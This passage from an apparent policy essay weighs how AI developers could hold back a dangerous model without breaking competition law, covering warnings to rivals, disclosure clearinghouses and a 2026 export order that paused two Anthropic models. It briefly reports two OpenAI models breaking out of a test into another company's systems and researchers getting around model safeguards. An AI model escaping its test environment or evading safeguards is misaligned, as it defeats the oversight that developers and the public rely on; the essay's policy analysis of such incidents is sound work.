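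The agreement should also keep the four from learning more than they need to. The Senate bill would protect companies that receive information only if they use it for safety and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. A could send its result to B's safety team, and B could bar that team from discussing it with the people who plan product launches. The agreement should not mention prices or divide customers.

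Some abuse would probably get through anyway. With a limit of 30 days, a false alarm would make customers wait an extra month for new models, while the companies would risk losing their protection and having to pay damages. That seems acceptable if the danger is real even occasionally, but not if developers report several false alarms for each real one. Nobody has the experience to say which is more likely. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse but still offer advice on how to structure AI safety talks, so even firm opponents do not want the companies to avoid the subject altogether.

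### Acting alone

A does not need anyone's permission to hold back its own model. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026 without needing its competitors to do the same, after two of its models broke out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted one of the two, an unreleased research model, and restricted researchers' access to it.

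This would solve A's problem for a few weeks at most, until B released a similar model.

An executive order in June 2026 made separate decisions more useful by setting up a voluntary government review of new models for up to 30 days before release, which matches the hold that A wants. Each of the four companies could submit its model and wait for the result without promising the others anything. A claimant would find it hard to prove a conspiracy from companies separately taking part in a government programme. However, B could skip the review or release its model before the review ended, and A would have no grounds to object.

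### One-way warnings

A could also warn its rivals on Monday without asking for anything in return. It would send them the test and say that its own model had failed, but leave out its release plans. The others could run the test that night. If their models failed too, each would have its own reasons to wait, including the risk of being sued by anyone injured with its model's help.

Even this may be difficult in practice. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had to be cautious even about discussing how to detect the copying of their models, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The lawyers may be too careful, but A's researchers would still need their approval. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member of the Forum, so a warning sent only through it could miss B, C or D.

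An information clearinghouse could make this easier. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed one through which developers, US agencies and other companies would share early warnings. A would report to the clearinghouse, whose staff could decide who needed to know and could also pass on the fix. The rivals would not have to speak to one another, which leaves less room for one to propose that they hold back together.

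Warnings and separate decisions would therefore achieve the first and third of A's aims within hours, and might achieve the second. A would still have no assurance that its rivals would wait, which is why stopping alone is so expensive.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A government order could supply that assurance, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could issue one quickly. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Department of Commerce directive requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

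The order followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials feared that people could use the method to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic disagreed, saying that the demonstration it had seen found only a few simple flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

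On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it. It lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

No approval procedure in the table has stopped the release of a dangerous product so quickly, and competition law was no obstacle because Anthropic made no agreement with its rivals. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Nolan reports that officials had found capabilities like those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. Within a month, the government had held back the newest models of two direct competitors by dealing with each separately, which is the closest thing to a coordinated hold so far.

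The government could send four letters to A and its rivals on Monday night, and obeying them would not be a conspiracy. The developers could also ask for the letters together, since American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. But they would have to avoid promising one another to hold back until the letters came.

The June order would be a poor model in other ways. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and B, C and D could not test for a capability or repair it from a letter like that. The order also shut out foreign employees, some of whom might have been the best people to write the fix. It stopped sales to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, so the same order might not stop B's release.

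The legal basis is also uncertain. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) listed export rules among the most promising powers the government already had for overseeing advanced AI. The department relied on one law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown calls the department's approach novel, because the department had previously held that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If a court ruled that export law does not cover online access, the government would lose its fastest tool.

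Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticises the secrecy of the process. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, or make clear why it had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. An order that starts with a tip from another company and applies to a single developer could also distort competition without any agreement between companies, because a rival could slow A down by persuading an official to act.

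Commerce could solve part of this problem by publishing a technical threshold that applied to every developer, which Mayer Brown says export law would allow. A would then know on Monday whether its result had crossed the threshold, and so would B, C and D when they ran the same test. They would still need a way to share the fix, and a foreign developer outside the government's reach could ignore the threshold.
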